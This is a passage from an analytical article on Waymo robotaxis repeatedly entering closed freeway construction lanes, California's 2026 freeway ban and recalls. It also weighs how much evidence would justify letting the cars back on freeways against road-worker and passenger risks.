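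Published accounts don't settle whether the cars involved on 9 November entered the same closure. They also disagree about Burlingame, where Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the three cars entered construction zones on separate occasions, whereas the DMV describes a single closure on a single day. The DMV's version is more likely to be right, since Engadget attributes its account to the DMV.

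The spring record shows that entries into closed areas cannot be assumed to be independent. Of the 13 cars in the first recall filing, 12 entered on two days. If 13 independent entries had been spread at random over the 188 days from the public launch to 18 May, the chance of seven or more falling on any one day would have been less than one in a billion. A closure stays in place for hours, so several cars can reach it and make the same mistake.

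Clustering also weakens the evidence that the events of 9 November provide about the new limits. Three independent entries would be about six times as likely under limits that had no effect as under limits that halved the rate. If the entries shared one closure, the ratio is only about 1.4, which is almost no evidence either way. The events do show that the fleet could still reach at least one closure under the limits. Because the hazard was to road workers, that was enough reason to tighten the limits without waiting for a statistically significant result.

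When entries cluster, an operator can use the first to anticipate the rest. The two filings list 24 entries. Waymo could have prevented at most 14 of them by closing the stretch of freeway to its fleet right after the first car entered on one day in April, one day in May, and 5 and 9 November. This figure assumes that the cars on each day met the same closure, but the April entries may have involved more than one construction zone.

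The first entry into a closed lane is hard to notice quickly, because the car may not detect that the lane is closed. The operator could look for differences in how its cars treat the same lane. If nine cars keep out of a lane and the tenth drives down it, either the nine or the tenth made an error, and remote staff can look at the images within a minute or two. The operator could also compare each car's position with the highway authority's list of closures. Neither check would help if the closure was too new to be on the list and every car misread it.

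### California's order

The DMV issued its order on 11 November, five days after the incident on Interstate 280. It declared an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones with workers, vehicles and equipment in them. The department also noted that the new incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

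The order applies to all California freeways. According to Freedom Bunker, it restricts both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, so Waymo can't run a car there without a human driver, even with no passengers. Waymo can still operate on surface streets, and it told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

The DMV relied on the recurrence of errors because it had no crash or injury to cite, so it did not have to estimate how likely a collision was. The milder powers that California had adopted in April made relying on recurrence easier, since it would have been hard to justify removing more than 1,000 robotaxis from Los Angeles streets because of errors on freeways.

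The order became public only on 17 November, when the *San Francisco Business Times* reported it. Waymo said the same day that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets to evaluate its performance. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the halt went further than California's order required. The halt affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the freeway markets outside the state.

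It is less clear when the national halt began. Hogan dates it to Wednesday 18 November, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported it the day before. According to Tiền Phong's account of the filing, all 4,488 cars were already under the interim remedy by 11 November, and Rivers describes that remedy as keeping the cars off freeways altogether. If both accounts are right, the cars had left the freeways almost a week before the public heard of it.

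Both recalls of 19 November covered 4,488 cars with fifth- or sixth-generation systems. The June recall had covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo was still developing the final remedy for closed lanes when Rivers reported on 30 November. A spokesperson called the two recalls "standard steps" in the company's approach to safety. Filing a recall is a standard step, but a second recall for nearly the same behaviour within six months means that the first remedy was inadequate.

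### What would justify a second return

This time, Waymo must satisfy the DMV before driverless cars return to California's freeways. It must demonstrate "effective corrective actions", with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The department will then review the corrections, but it has published no failure rate, mileage or number of closures that would be enough.

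A useful standard would count separate closures and sort them by type. Three thousand closures without a car entering one would support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, but if all of them were marked with neat rows of cones, they would provide little evidence about traffic breaks or ramps closed only by a sign. Traffic breaks may be too rare to collect in ordinary driving, but Waymo could stage them on a closed road with the Highway Patrol's help. Sixty staged breaks without a failure would support a failure rate of at most 5%, which is modest evidence but stronger than a single viral video.

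A careful specialist at the wheel of a test car takes over before it enters a closed lane, so the test may record no entries however bad the software is. Waymo would therefore have to replay each takeover in simulation and count it as a failure if the car would have entered the lane. It should also run the new software on recordings of all 24 known entries. Passing would be only a minimum requirement, since the engineers will have tuned the software on those same recordings.

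The quiet summer is a reason to reopen the freeways in stages, even after good tests. Waymo could begin with a few cars, or with stretches where the highway authority reports no work, and add more as the number of closures without an entry grows. The DMV could decide in advance what would bring the restriction back, such as a single confirmed entry, and keep it in place until the entry is explained. In October, that rule would have taken the cars off the freeways after the first entry instead of the eleventh.

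### A good average and a known hazard

Waymo defends itself by citing its overall record. In June, Engadget quoted the company's claim that its cars have 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers. By November, Rivers was quoting a claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in the previous year as the fleet grew.

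If these figures are right, a restriction that protects road workers could injure other people, and nobody will connect those injuries with the restriction. Without freeways, robotaxi trips take longer and may become more expensive, so some passengers will switch to Uber, Lyft or their own cars. Those who keep using robotaxis will spend more time on surface streets, where there are junctions and pedestrians.

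This argument is consistent with the DMV's. In the formula R = Σ p(c) × r(c), Waymo's figures measure the severity-weighted sum, while the DMV is concerned with a single term. The sum can be low even when r(c) is very high for one condition, if that condition is rare. So far, the crash figures also exclude the closure entries, because none of the eleven in autumn ended in a collision. The averages come largely from surface streets, where Waymo has driven for much longer, so they may not describe its freeway driving.

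The dispute depends on how often entering a closed lane would lead to a serious crash, as an estimate with invented traffic figures shows. Suppose the restriction moves 200,000 miles a week to human drivers, who have one serious crash per 5 million miles, or about 2.1 a year over that distance. If Waymo's cars would have had 92% fewer, the restriction causes about 1.9 extra serious crashes a year. Eleven entries into closed lanes in 40 days would add up to about 100 a year. The restriction therefore prevents more serious crashes than it causes if more than about 1 entry in 50 would lead to one.

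Nobody knows whether the real chance of a collision per entry is above or below 1 in 50. Even if all 24 known entries passed without a collision, that would only rule out a chance above about 12%, and the bound is weaker because the entries are clustered. Hogan expects that the cars avoid obstacles well enough that the traffic break would not have ended too badly, but he thinks even a small chance of a runaway robotaxi is unacceptable to regulators and Waymo.

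The two risks also fall on different people. A passenger chooses the ride and benefits from it, while a road worker relies on the cones to keep traffic away and gets nothing in return for the risk. Infobae reports warnings from transport unions and road workers' associations, and adds that eye contact with a driver often prevents accidents near maintenance crews. That different people bear these risks is a reason not to offset one against the other, though it doesn't make a worker's injury worse than a passenger's.

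Before the freeway launch, Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies were transparent about safety. She might be right about a crash that nobody could have foreseen, but society would be much less likely to accept a worker's death in a closed lane after two dozen earlier entries, a recall and a failed remedy.

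The average is a strong argument against withdrawing the whole fleet. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the California Teamsters have demanded that Waymo lose its licence. Without the licence, Waymo could not offer driverless rides anywhere in California, even on surface streets far from any closed freeway lane. But the average is a weak argument against the freeway restriction while the repair is unfinished. Waymo had tried a narrower limit on 6 November, which lasted three days.

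Once the repair has passed a demanding test, extending the restriction will bring road crews little benefit. If Waymo's safety figures also hold on freeways, each further month will move trips to more dangerous drivers. The DMV hasn't said how much evidence is enough, so neither Waymo nor the unions can yet tell when the repair has been tested sufficiently.
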